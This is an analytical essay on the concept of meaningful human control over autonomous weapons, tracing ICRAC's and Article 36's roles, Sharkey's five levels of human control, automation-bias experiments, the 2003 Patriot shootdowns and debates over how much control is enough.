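# ICRAC and the concept of meaningful human control over weapons

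## What "meaningful human control" means and where it came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, keep real and informed control over the use of weapons. The phrase entered international debate in 2013, when Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law and policy, made it the central idea of a paper on autonomous weapons. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have argued about it ever since, and much of the argument is about the word "meaningful".

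Roff and Moyes (2016) give two premises for including the word "meaningful" in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a paper for delegates in Geneva. Richard Moyes runs Article 36, and Heather Roff worked with him under a research grant. Their first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out this second case, which a requirement for human control alone would allow.

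An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Moyes described how such weapons work to a House of Lords committee, in the UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). A commander activates the weapon over some area, and exactly where and when it applies force then depends on its sensors detecting something that matches a stored target profile. Missile-defence systems already work this way, monitoring an area of sky and responding when a radar signature matches. The defining feature is autonomy in selecting and attacking targets, which *Autonomous weapons* (2014), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls the "critical functions". A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks the targets and fires.

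Anyone who attacks in war has three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. They must distinguish civilians from fighters, not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and take precautions to spare civilians. One of the oldest questions in the debate is whether a machine could ever fulfil these duties.

States have mostly discussed meaningful human control in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. A 1995 protocol pre-emptively banned blinding lasers, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent. States held the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts, which drafts texts on the subject, later took over the work.

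### ICRAC before the phrase

Concern about losing control of weapons predates the phrase "meaningful human control". In September 2009 four academics met in Sheffield and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which is unrelated to the ICRC. They were Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield; Jürgen Altmann of the technical university in Dortmund; Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology in New York; and Robert Sparrow of Monash University in Melbourne. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) does not contain the words "human control", but it called for talks on arms control for military robots and proposed discussing a prohibition on armed autonomous systems, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

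The Berlin Statement, which came out of a workshop that ICRAC convened in October 2010, ends with a warning about the "loss of human control" over security, lethal force and the conduct of war. A principle in the middle of the text was probably more useful for what came later. Under this principle, machines must not decide on the application of force, and wherever someone has to make such a decision, at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for it. The drafters expected negotiators to supply rigorous definitions and allowed for exceptions, for example where militaries had long used automation or where it protected people from immediate threats.

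The statement passed by majority vote, and participants disagreed about its wording and about the ethics and political strategy behind it. Some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people, including the four founders, endorsed it by name.

Asaro (2012), by one of ICRAC's founders, came very close to the later phrase. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* argued that wherever a system could start using lethal force by itself, a person must be "meaningfully involved" in each decision about whether it does so. The article does not use the exact words "meaningful human control", but it contains much of the idea. Asaro held that including a human in the process is necessary but not sufficient. He imagined a poorly trained person whose job is to verify a list of targets streaming across a screen and press a button. If hurried or short of information, such a person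 "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro therefore argued that the human must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the decision. He also noted that such a treaty would be unusual because it would govern how people decide to use a weapon, while earlier arms control treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects.

### Article 36's paper of April 2013

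Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) is on its face a commentary on British defence policy. It starts from a promise by Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, who told the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise and compared it with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note on unmanned systems.

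The ministry's note describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fired on the basis of its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority. It added that "this would be entirely legal" provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement. The ministry expected testing to be slow and very expensive, and noted that distinction and proportionality call for "sophisticated judgement". Its doctrine still left open the possibility of lawful attacks in which no human assessed the target or approved the shot, even though one of its ministers had promised that humans would always be in control.

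Article 36 thought the ministry had misunderstood the law. The ministry's note treated distinction and proportionality as problems that a sufficiently clever machine might solve. Article 36 replied that they have no definitive solution. It argued that nobody can state when civilian harm becomes excessive, so applying the proportionality rule requires a person's moral judgment, and that the law has force because people who are free to break it choose to comply.

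Article 36 also had a more practical complaint. The ministry believed that some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and there is little clutter. Ship-mounted anti-missile systems and some sensor-fuzed munitions already work this way. The case for their lawfulness is that the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where, or for how long, the weapon functions. Article 36 saw a "slippery slope" towards less human control because the ministry gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be.

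So Article 36 asked Britain to spell out what control meant, and offered three requirements as a minimum:

- Information: the operator, and others who plan the attack, need to know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested a specific object as a target, what the mission is for, and what effects the weapon will have there, both at once and in the longer term.
- Action: a human operator must take a positive step to start the attack.
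- Accountability: the people who assess the information and execute the attack must answer for its outcome.

Read strictly, the requirement of positive action excludes a weapon that fires unless someone objects in time. This exclusion matters for the levels of control that Sharkey later drew up.

The requirements apply to "individual attacks", a term Article 36 chose carefully. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control ceases to be meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects. Information becomes outdated, so what a commander knew about a road junction at launch is a poor guide to who is there six hours later.

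The same reasoning explains why it is not enough for a human to set a mission's parameters. Nobody envisaged a weapon so autonomous that no person would set at least some of them, such as the area or the type of target. If setting them were enough, every weapon would count as controlled and Lord Astor's promise would exclude nothing. The paper gives no measure, in minutes or square kilometres, of where one attack ends and the next begins. Moyes was still dealing with this question ten years later, when he told the Lords committee that munitions such as the HAROP, which can fly over an area for a long time looking for a matching target, were "on the boundaries" of what his organisation would accept.

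In March 2013 the British government answered that existing law sufficed and that it had no plans to call for a ban. Article 36 argued that if Britain believed the law already excluded fully autonomous weapons, it should support a treaty making this explicit, and that if it believed the law allowed them, that was a further reason to write the requirement down. Britain also reviews the legality of new weapons, as required by the treaty article after which the organisation is named, and reviewers can hardly check for human involvement without a definition of it.

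### Who contributed what

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the term. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an August 2019 ICRAC working paper by ICRAC members Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits Article 36 a little more narrowly, with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. A footnote in the paper cites an earlier use of the expression by Thomas K. Adams, a retired US Army officer.

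Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. That December, *Aviation Week* quoted him as saying that coming systems will function "increasingly without meaningful human intervention", in an article that I. M. Esperto (2001) copied to a pilots' forum. Adams had therefore already used "meaningful" to express the same worry, but with "intervention" where Article 36 has "control". He was also forecasting a loss of human control, while Article 36 was asking for a legal rule against it. "Coined" may be slightly too strong, but the 2013 paper does not cite Adams, and the phrase as a demand does seem to start with Article 36.

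ICRAC's share is harder to measure, because the two organisations overlapped. The 2013 paper describes Article 36's staff as "part of" ICRAC. Matthew Bolton, who wrote Article 36's call for a ban in March 2012 together with Moyes and Thomas Nash, appears as a member on ICRAC's website in October 2013. Asaro cites that call in his article. (Article 36 presents itself, in Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, as the first non-governmental organisation to demand a prohibition. That sits awkwardly with the Berlin Statement, unless one discounts the majority vote of a workshop.)

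These links are on record, but Asaro's influence on the three requirements is an inference. In 2012 he asked for time, information and accountability in every case, and within a year Article 36 asked for information, action and accountability in every attack. The two lists are closely similar, but none of the eighteen footnotes in the 2013 paper cites Asaro or any ICRAC text, and people who start from the same law and share the same worries could well arrive at similar lists.

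From 2014 ICRAC members worked on the concept in public. In March, at an expert meeting documented in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), Sharkey gave a paper on "human supervisory control", in which a person oversees a machine that does part of the task itself. The ICRC recorded that some people now wanted a legal norm "requiring, and defining" meaningful human control. In May Sharkey debated the roboticist Ronald Arkin in front of the CCW's member states, according to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014). Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might obey the law better than soldiers do. In its closing statement at that meeting, ICRAC called for "clear standards for meaningful human control". Sparrow and Moyes attended a separate UNIDIR meeting on the concept the same month, though the published list of names does not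 show who argued what.

Roff's contribution probably should not be credited to ICRAC. She wrote her briefing with Moyes under a grant to Arizona State University in partnership with Article 36, and her listed posts do not include one at ICRAC.

### Why states took it up, and the trouble with vagueness

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), the coalition to which both ICRAC and Article 36 belong, counted only five delegations that explicitly asked for a ban at the CCW meeting of May 2014: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. By contrast, many states welcomed meaningful human control as a useful basis for discussion, according to UNIDIR, while others wanted it developed further.

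UNIDIR's analysis partly explains the difference. The phrase is easy to understand, so governments without technical experts can join the discussion. It also lets delegates discuss what a human must do without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins, or predicting what engineers will build next. And it is vague in a way that helps negotiators, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call "constructive ambiguity". Governments that want a ban can read the phrase as requiring one, while those with missile defences can read it as describing what their crews already do.

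UNIDIR compared the phrase with two other ways of framing the talks. States could ask only how predictably a weapon would comply with existing law. Testers could measure this, at least in theory, but the approach assumes that the law already covers every relevant ethical concern. Or states could require that a human intend each killing, but they would then have to decide whether the designer's, the programmer's or the commander's intent counts. UNIDIR judged meaningful human control broad enough to cover both approaches.

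One objection to the phrase is that it is broad enough for everyone to accept and so hides what they disagree about. Much of the evidence for this comes from UNIDIR itself. By 2014 people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks" from Article 36's wording, which left it unclear whether the human was supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. They also disagreed about what "control" meant. Some took it to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target. Others thought that careful design and reliable performance could amount to control without a human being involved in each attack. A government that held the second view could sign a treaty requiring meaningful human control and then field the kind of weapon that Article 36 wanted to forbid.

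UNIDIR cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May 2014 meeting. Agreement on the general idea also did not bring agreement on its content. Amoroso and Tamburrini found that by 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council accepted some continuing human role. Russia did not doubt the need for "human control over the machine". China called concepts such as meaningful human control "rather general" and asked for more detail.

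In reply to the objection, UNIDIR suggested that the concept may not need a precise definition, since states already accept treaties on the law of war that use terms such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them. This is a fair answer to anyone who would put off negotiating until the definition is perfect, but a weaker reason to leave the phrase as it is. States may disagree over which weapons cause unnecessary suffering, but they know that the term refers to the injuries a weapon inflicts. In 2014 they had not yet agreed on what a human had to control. UNIDIR itself put limited weight on the comparison, writing that a binding norm would need a shared understanding of how such control works in practice and calling the concept an approach, "not a solution".

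Article 36 (2016) largely conceded that "meaningful" is vague, but argued that "appropriate" (the word in US policy), "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody defined the necessary form of control. It still preferred "meaningful" because the word is more general and suggests human meaning rather than something bureaucratic, but it urged states not to get stuck on the choice. Some critics still object to the word. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the whole debate and proposes "mindful" instead, to stress deliberate, conscious judgment. Article 36's argument applies to "mindful" too, because somebody still has to specify what the mindful person must know and do before the weapon fires.

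## Sharkey's five levels of human control

Article 36 had listed what an operator must know and do. Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, asked how a person and a computer program divide the work of an attack, and what each division does to the person's thinking. In 2018 he set out five levels in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short paper for ICRAC:

| Level | Who does what, in Sharkey's words | Sharkey's verdict |
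|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a human deliberates about a target before initiating any attack" | The ideal |
| 2 | "program provides a list of targets and a human chooses which to attack" | Acceptable only if the human has time to deliberate |
| 3 | "program selects target and a human must approve before attack" | Unacceptable |
| 4 | "program selects target and a human has restricted time to veto" | Unacceptable |
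| 5 | "program selects target and initiates attack without human involvement" | Unacceptable |

Sharkey adapted the levels from research on supervisory control, and the 2018 paper refers readers to his fuller treatment in *Staying in the loop* (2016). That chapter proposes describing weapons by their level of supervisory control, instead of as "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous", to make it clearer who commands and who is responsible. Engineers had long used a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, reproduces a version of it. At the sixth level, the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is almost exactly Sharkey's level 4. The top four levels of the older scale differ mainly in whether the computer informs anyone after it has acted. Sharkey uses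 a single level for all four, which makes sense for weapons because informing someone after an attack is too late to help the target.

### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a division of human reasoning into two types. People use fast, automatic reasoning for practised tasks such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis, but need slow, deliberate reasoning for tasks such as making a diplomatic decision. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls these System 1 and System 2 in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person can override it, but deliberation takes attention and memory, and stress or pressure for a quick answer easily disrupts it.

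Sharkey takes from Kahneman four faults of automatic reasoning that matter when someone has to judge a target. People who reason automatically overlook ambiguity and suppress doubt, so a possible legitimate target looks like a certain one. They also invent causes and intentions. An observer who sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck may infer that they are loading rifles. Third, they readily believe suggestions and then favour evidence that confirms them, which is called automation bias when the suggestion comes from a computer.

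The last fault is to build a story from the evidence at hand without asking what is missing, which Kahneman sums up as "what you see is all there is". In Sharkey's example, an operator sees a man firing a rifle and may take him for a hostile fighter. A look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. The operator is right that the man is firing a rifle, so a sharper camera would not help. The operator needs a reason to look at the rest of the hillside and enough time to do so.

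Sharkey's case against levels 3 and 4 depends less on this theory than his primer suggests. Even if psychologists abandoned the idea of two systems, his case would hold as long as operators accept a computer's suggestions too readily, especially when hurried, and researchers can test directly whether they do.

### Why approval or a veto may be little control

At level 1 a commander knows the target area at the time of the attack, can react if something changes, and has time to think about the target and the likely effects. Level 2 could be acceptable if the person actually assesses whether any of the suggested targets is lawful, and is free to conclude that none is. Sharkey worries most about ranked lists, because an operator short of time will tend to take the top entry.

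At level 3 the operator keeps a formal power over every attack, since nothing fires without approval. But the program has already picked one object out of everything its sensors detected, and the operator may see little except the evidence for choosing it, which leaves few grounds for refusing. Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets operators feel the machine is in charge and distance themselves from what they are doing. Sharkey is stricter here than Article 36, whose requirement of a positive human action is met by pressing "approve".

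At level 4, an attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it before the time runs out. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, but an operator who is still in doubt at the deadline has allowed the attack. Level 5 describes an autonomous weapon system, which Sharkey rejects outright.

Levels 2 and 3 are more alike than Sharkey's verdicts on them suggest. A system that lists only one target is a level 3 system, and an officer with an hour to study a single proposed target may deliberate far more than one who picks from a list in ten seconds. Sharkey makes the acceptability of level 2 depend on the time available, but he makes no such allowance for level 3. To justify treating them differently, he would need evidence that approving a single suggestion impairs judgment even when there is no rush. Amoroso and Tamburrini later revised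 the levels.

### What the experiments found

To support this, Sharkey cites one experiment by Cummings on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. He reports that operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The experiment appears to be one that Cummings and Guerlain describe. After about an hour and a half of training, 64 undergraduates at the University of Virginia each worked through two scenarios on paper. In each, a new target had appeared, and they had to circle the best missile to send to it on a printed grid of missiles and targets. In one scenario, shaded circles ranked three candidate missiles. For half the students this ranking was wrong, because they had intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

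The students decided faster with the ranking than without it (p < .001). They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = .024), but having a ranking made no significant difference to overall accuracy (p = .222).

This is weak evidence for rejecting level 3 outright. The students were choosing missiles, so none of them had to judge whether a target was lawful. They were also shown three ranked options, which looks more like level 2 on Sharkey's scale. Cummings and Guerlain wrote that the accuracy results "do not establish cause and effect", though they were worried enough to leave recommendations out of their next prototype.

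Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task, with advice from a computer. Thirty-nine of the 40 subjects followed incorrect advice, although other indications contradicted it and they could have checked. In a follow-up experiment, people who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer such errors, which suggests that the bias can be reduced.

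Some evidence also favours computer advice. In an experiment in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an automated aid responded correctly 88.67% of the time, compared with 83.68% for people without one. The aid is preferable if only the number of mistakes matters. It is harder to argue that the people using it were in control, because the aid itself was 88% reliable, and they would have scored almost the same by passing on its answers.

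The strongest recent evidence against Sharkey comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%.

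Those percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following wrong advice and members of the public had an 18.2% chance. Both figures are far below 39 people out of 40.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. That figure would suggest that distrust is the bigger problem, but it probably overstates the distrust. The total of 516 cadet trials is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the cadet must have already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change.

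The gap between cadets and the public counts against the idea that approval inevitably becomes a rubber stamp. Kahn and colleagues think military and AI training may explain the gap, but they did not test this, and the public took the survey three years before the cadets. The study's design also helped, because every participant made an identification before seeing any advice, whereas an operator at level 3 sees the program's answer first. Asking operators to make their own judgment first might be a good safeguard, but it takes time, which militaries often buy these systems to save. Better software may not solve the problem either, since a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

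### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Sharkey illustrates the danger of a hurried veto with the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in what he calls "the 2004 Iraq war". Both shootings happened in 2003. He probably took the wrong year from Cummings's 2006 article, which he cites and which makes the same mistake. Sharkey and Cummings also both count three dead pilots, although one of the three was a navigator.

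John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode (Sharkey's level 3), a human must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode (level 4), the system fires unless a human stops it. The two aircraft seem to have been shot down in different modes.

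The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 (early on 23 March local time), according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As it began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply, most likely because of a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot crew fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both men on board.

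The crew had about one minute to decide, whereas Cummings mentions a ten-second veto. The ministry's board of inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and "to trust the Patriot system". If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board also criticised the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were far broader than the threat from Iraq required.

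Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-autonomous mode and that a human operator accepted the wrong identification. This fits the ministry's account, in which the crew launched the missile. The Tornado shootdown is therefore a good example of the danger Sharkey sees in level 3, but a poor example of a failed veto.

After this shooting, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the date given by The Register (2004), radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in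 automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 and killed him.

This was level 4, with a human step that commanders had added for safety. The director's order set off the attack, although he had not decided to attack anything. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the army had trained them to do.

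Hawley's wider conclusion, which is close to Sharkey's, is that people are bad at watching a system through hours when nothing happens and then understanding it within a minute. He says officials have claimed "positive human control" over such systems when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. But he also thinks defence against a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation, because human operators could not keep up. He asks for much better training and a healthy distrust of the machine. Sharkey's paper makes no exception for such defences, and critics have objected that many existing weapons would fail his conditions.

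More human judgment does not always mean fewer mistakes, either. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Cummings blames a confusing display, which led the crew to think the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. On either account, the crew had the data to make a better decision.

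### The five conditions

Sharkey's 2018 paper ends with five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. be fully aware of the target area and its context when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning, such as a target that is no longer legitimate;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
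4. have enough time to deliberate on the target, on whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and on the likely and possible accidental effects;
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Meaningful control requires meeting every condition. The Tornado's attackers failed the first, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case failed at least the first and third.

Sharkey and Brehm (2014) published all five conditions in *Losing control of our humanity*, in nearly the same words as the 2018 paper, three months before the CCW meeting of May 2014. They presented the conditions as what level 1 requires and called this "engaged human control". Their article also contained an early version of the five levels, with the same verdicts. Maya Brehm was a consultant for Article 36, so the conditions first appeared in a joint work by people from ICRAC and Article 36. ICRAC (2014)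 listed no conditions in its closing statement at the May meeting. Roff is also partly connected to this history, since she delivered a legal statement for ICRAC (2014) at that meeting.

### A list of targets and seconds for each

If an officer has half an hour to go through a software-generated list of 100 suspected fighters and their locations, that leaves 18 seconds for each suspect. The officer is then in much the same position as Asaro's hurried button-presser.

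This is nominally level 2, because the program provides a list and a human chooses from it. But the officer has no time to compare the entries and can only approve or reject each in turn, which is level 3 repeated a hundred times. If the attacks go ahead on every name the officer has not struck out by the deadline, it is level 4.

The fourth condition, time to deliberate, clearly fails. The first almost certainly fails too, since nobody can learn in 18 seconds who else is in a building. The second fails unless someone checks again just before each attack, because the suspect may have left and a family may have arrived. It is harder to tell from outside whether the officer takes an active mental part, but someone who checks a single detail and moves on probably does not. The fifth condition could still hold if a pilot can turn back. Being able to abort does not make up for the other failures,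 because the officer would have to know that something was wrong to do so.

Early reports about Lavender, a program the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected militants, described something very like this, in which a human had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Lavender is therefore a disputed example.

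American forces have used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that it helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before that war, an army corps using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff. None of these figures measures how long anyone spent on a particular target, which one would need to know to place Maven on Sharkey's scale.

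Sharkey's levels describe only the person at the screen. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the most important human decision may have been how confident the software had to be before it added someone to its list. Even an officer with plenty of time would be working from a list whose error rate somebody else had already accepted. The broad criteria in Patriot's computer raise the same problem.

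## How much control is enough

How much control a person needs over an attack depends on what they are there to do. In their 2019 paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore begin with the reasons for requiring control and derive the human's tasks from them. In *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter version for the European Society of International Law, they call the requirement as it then stood "little more than an empty box".

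Their three reasons are also the usual ones for a ban: machines cannot meet the duties of humanitarian law, there may be no one to hold responsible for what they do, and killing by machine offends human dignity.

### Three arguments and three jobs

The legal argument is that an autonomous weapon would be worse than a competent, conscientious soldier at telling civilians from fighters and at weighing civilian harm against military advantage. In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini thought that matching such a soldier would require solving many deep research problems in AI, and that machine-learning systems make bizarre mistakes a person would easily notice. But this argument rests on what machines cannot yet do. The experiments they cite for the bizarre mistakes date from 2014, and AI has changed enormously since. If a weapon came to spare civilians more reliably than soldiers do, as Arkin thinks possible,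 humanitarian law would seem to favour using it.

Article 36 replies that the law addresses people, whatever the state of technology. A munition programmed to strike the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle runs a process rather than applying the rule of distinction, and a commander has to anticipate the results when judging whether the attack is lawful. A better sensor makes that judgment easier but does not replace it. This seems a correct reading of the law, which puts the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The argument leaves open how long before the attack the commander may make the judgment, and much of the later disagreement is about that.

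The accountability argument concerns cases where a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a human attacker did it. The commander, the operator, the manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each argue that they played a limited part and could not have foreseen the result. A conviction requires a guilty state of mind, which perhaps nobody had.

One answer is that a person has always decided to use the weapon. Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, give this answer in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). A commander should know when the weapon's behaviour becomes uncertain, and must answer for the consequences of using it in an unsuitable place. Roff has compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose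 handlers are guilty of dereliction of duty if they train or look after the animals badly.

These answers work when someone was careless, but they identify no culprit when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon failed anyway. It is not obvious that anyone should go to prison in that case. Recklessness falls between these two cases, and experts disagree about the law on it. Amoroso and Tamburrini include it among the states of mind that can support a conviction, while Roff and Moyes write that international law has no framework for prosecuting individuals for recklessness during hostilities.

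Requiring a human operator does not close the gap by itself. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives the two Patriot shootings as a real example of the gap, and people were at the controls both times.

The dignity argument is that people attacked by a machine cannot appeal to a shared humanity. At the ICRC's 2014 expert meeting, the argument was that it matters how people are killed, even when they are lawful targets. But soldiers under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone either. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which does not disrespect its prey by hunting it. Robert Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to support a prohibition.

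The remaining argument is that somebody chose to shell those soldiers, whereas perhaps nobody chose the people an autonomous weapon kills. This argument is much weaker against a gun that shoots down missiles, although Amoroso and Tamburrini extend it to decisions about property.

They derive one job for the human from each argument. The human must act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive harm. The human must carry legal responsibility. The human must also make the moral decision about other people's lives, because a machine is not a moral agent.

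The jobs need not be done at the same time. An officer can accept responsibility for an attack hours before it happens, but can act as a fail-safe only while able to see what is happening and stop it. A rule that confines human control to the planning stage could therefore establish responsibility but do little for safety.

### Scharre and the catapult

ICRAC presented three minimum standards in a statement on technical issues on 14 May 2014, two days before its closing statement. They condense Sharkey's five conditions and require, among other things, "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a quick way to call off the attack. Paul Scharre attacked these standards in 2014 and quotes all three in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014). UNIDIR mentioned them when it reported his criticism.

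Scharre argues that this test rules out many weapons that nobody objects to. If it were read strictly, he wrote, "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult would be banned". Horowitz and Scharre add that nobody can call back a stone once it has left the sling, and that commanders have only recently been able to redirect or abort anything in flight. They also think a standard that armies have rarely or never met cannot explain what is new about autonomy.

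This criticism of ICRAC's wording is hard to answer, because no commander has "full" awareness. It is weaker against the reasons behind the wording. A stone is in the air for a few seconds, so very little can change before it lands, while a munition that searches for hours may arrive in a different situation from the one its commander approved. ICRAC could have made the need for a power to abort depend on how long a weapon operates by itself, but it did not.

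ICRAC was open to exempting some weapons that failed its standard for human control. Its closing statement said that allowances for "certain purely defensive, automated systems might be acceptable". Such an exemption could cover missile defence, but not artillery or the many missiles that operators cannot call back after launch.

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons now, in ground, air and naval combat, and looked for what the cases had in common. A fighter pilot may have seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, with all the information coming from sensors and computers. They still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot understands the weapon and the situation and is not just pressing a button when a light comes on. They arrive at three components:

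- people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have proper training.

Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and they let one person rely on decisions others have made. Their version is far easier for armed forces to accept. It may also add little to existing law, since whether the information is enough depends on whether the attack is lawful. They say that people disagree about whether meaningful human control is a new legal requirement or a way of complying with existing ones, and they take no side.

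Scharre would draw the line based on who selects the specific target or group of targets. If a machine does so and no human can intervene, he considers the weapon fully autonomous. In 2014 he knew of only two such weapons: the Israeli Harpy, which flies around looking for enemy radars, and the PMK-2, a mine that releases a torpedo.

Scharre thought the scarcity of weapons that choose their own targets was instructive, because the technology was decades old. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship missile that could search a wide area, but officers did not know where to fire it unless they knew where the Soviet ships were, and it left service in the 1990s. Missiles are expensive to waste, so armed forces have their own reasons to keep a person in charge. Scharre expected the pressure to give up that control to come from jamming, because someone must decide in advance whether a weapon that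 loses contact may go on choosing targets.

### Control while planning, or control over each attack

The Dutch advisers distinguished two loops in 2015. In the narrow loop, someone or something selects and engages a specific target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing the results. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets matching preset criteria after a human decides to deploy it, and that nobody can stop once the attack has begun.

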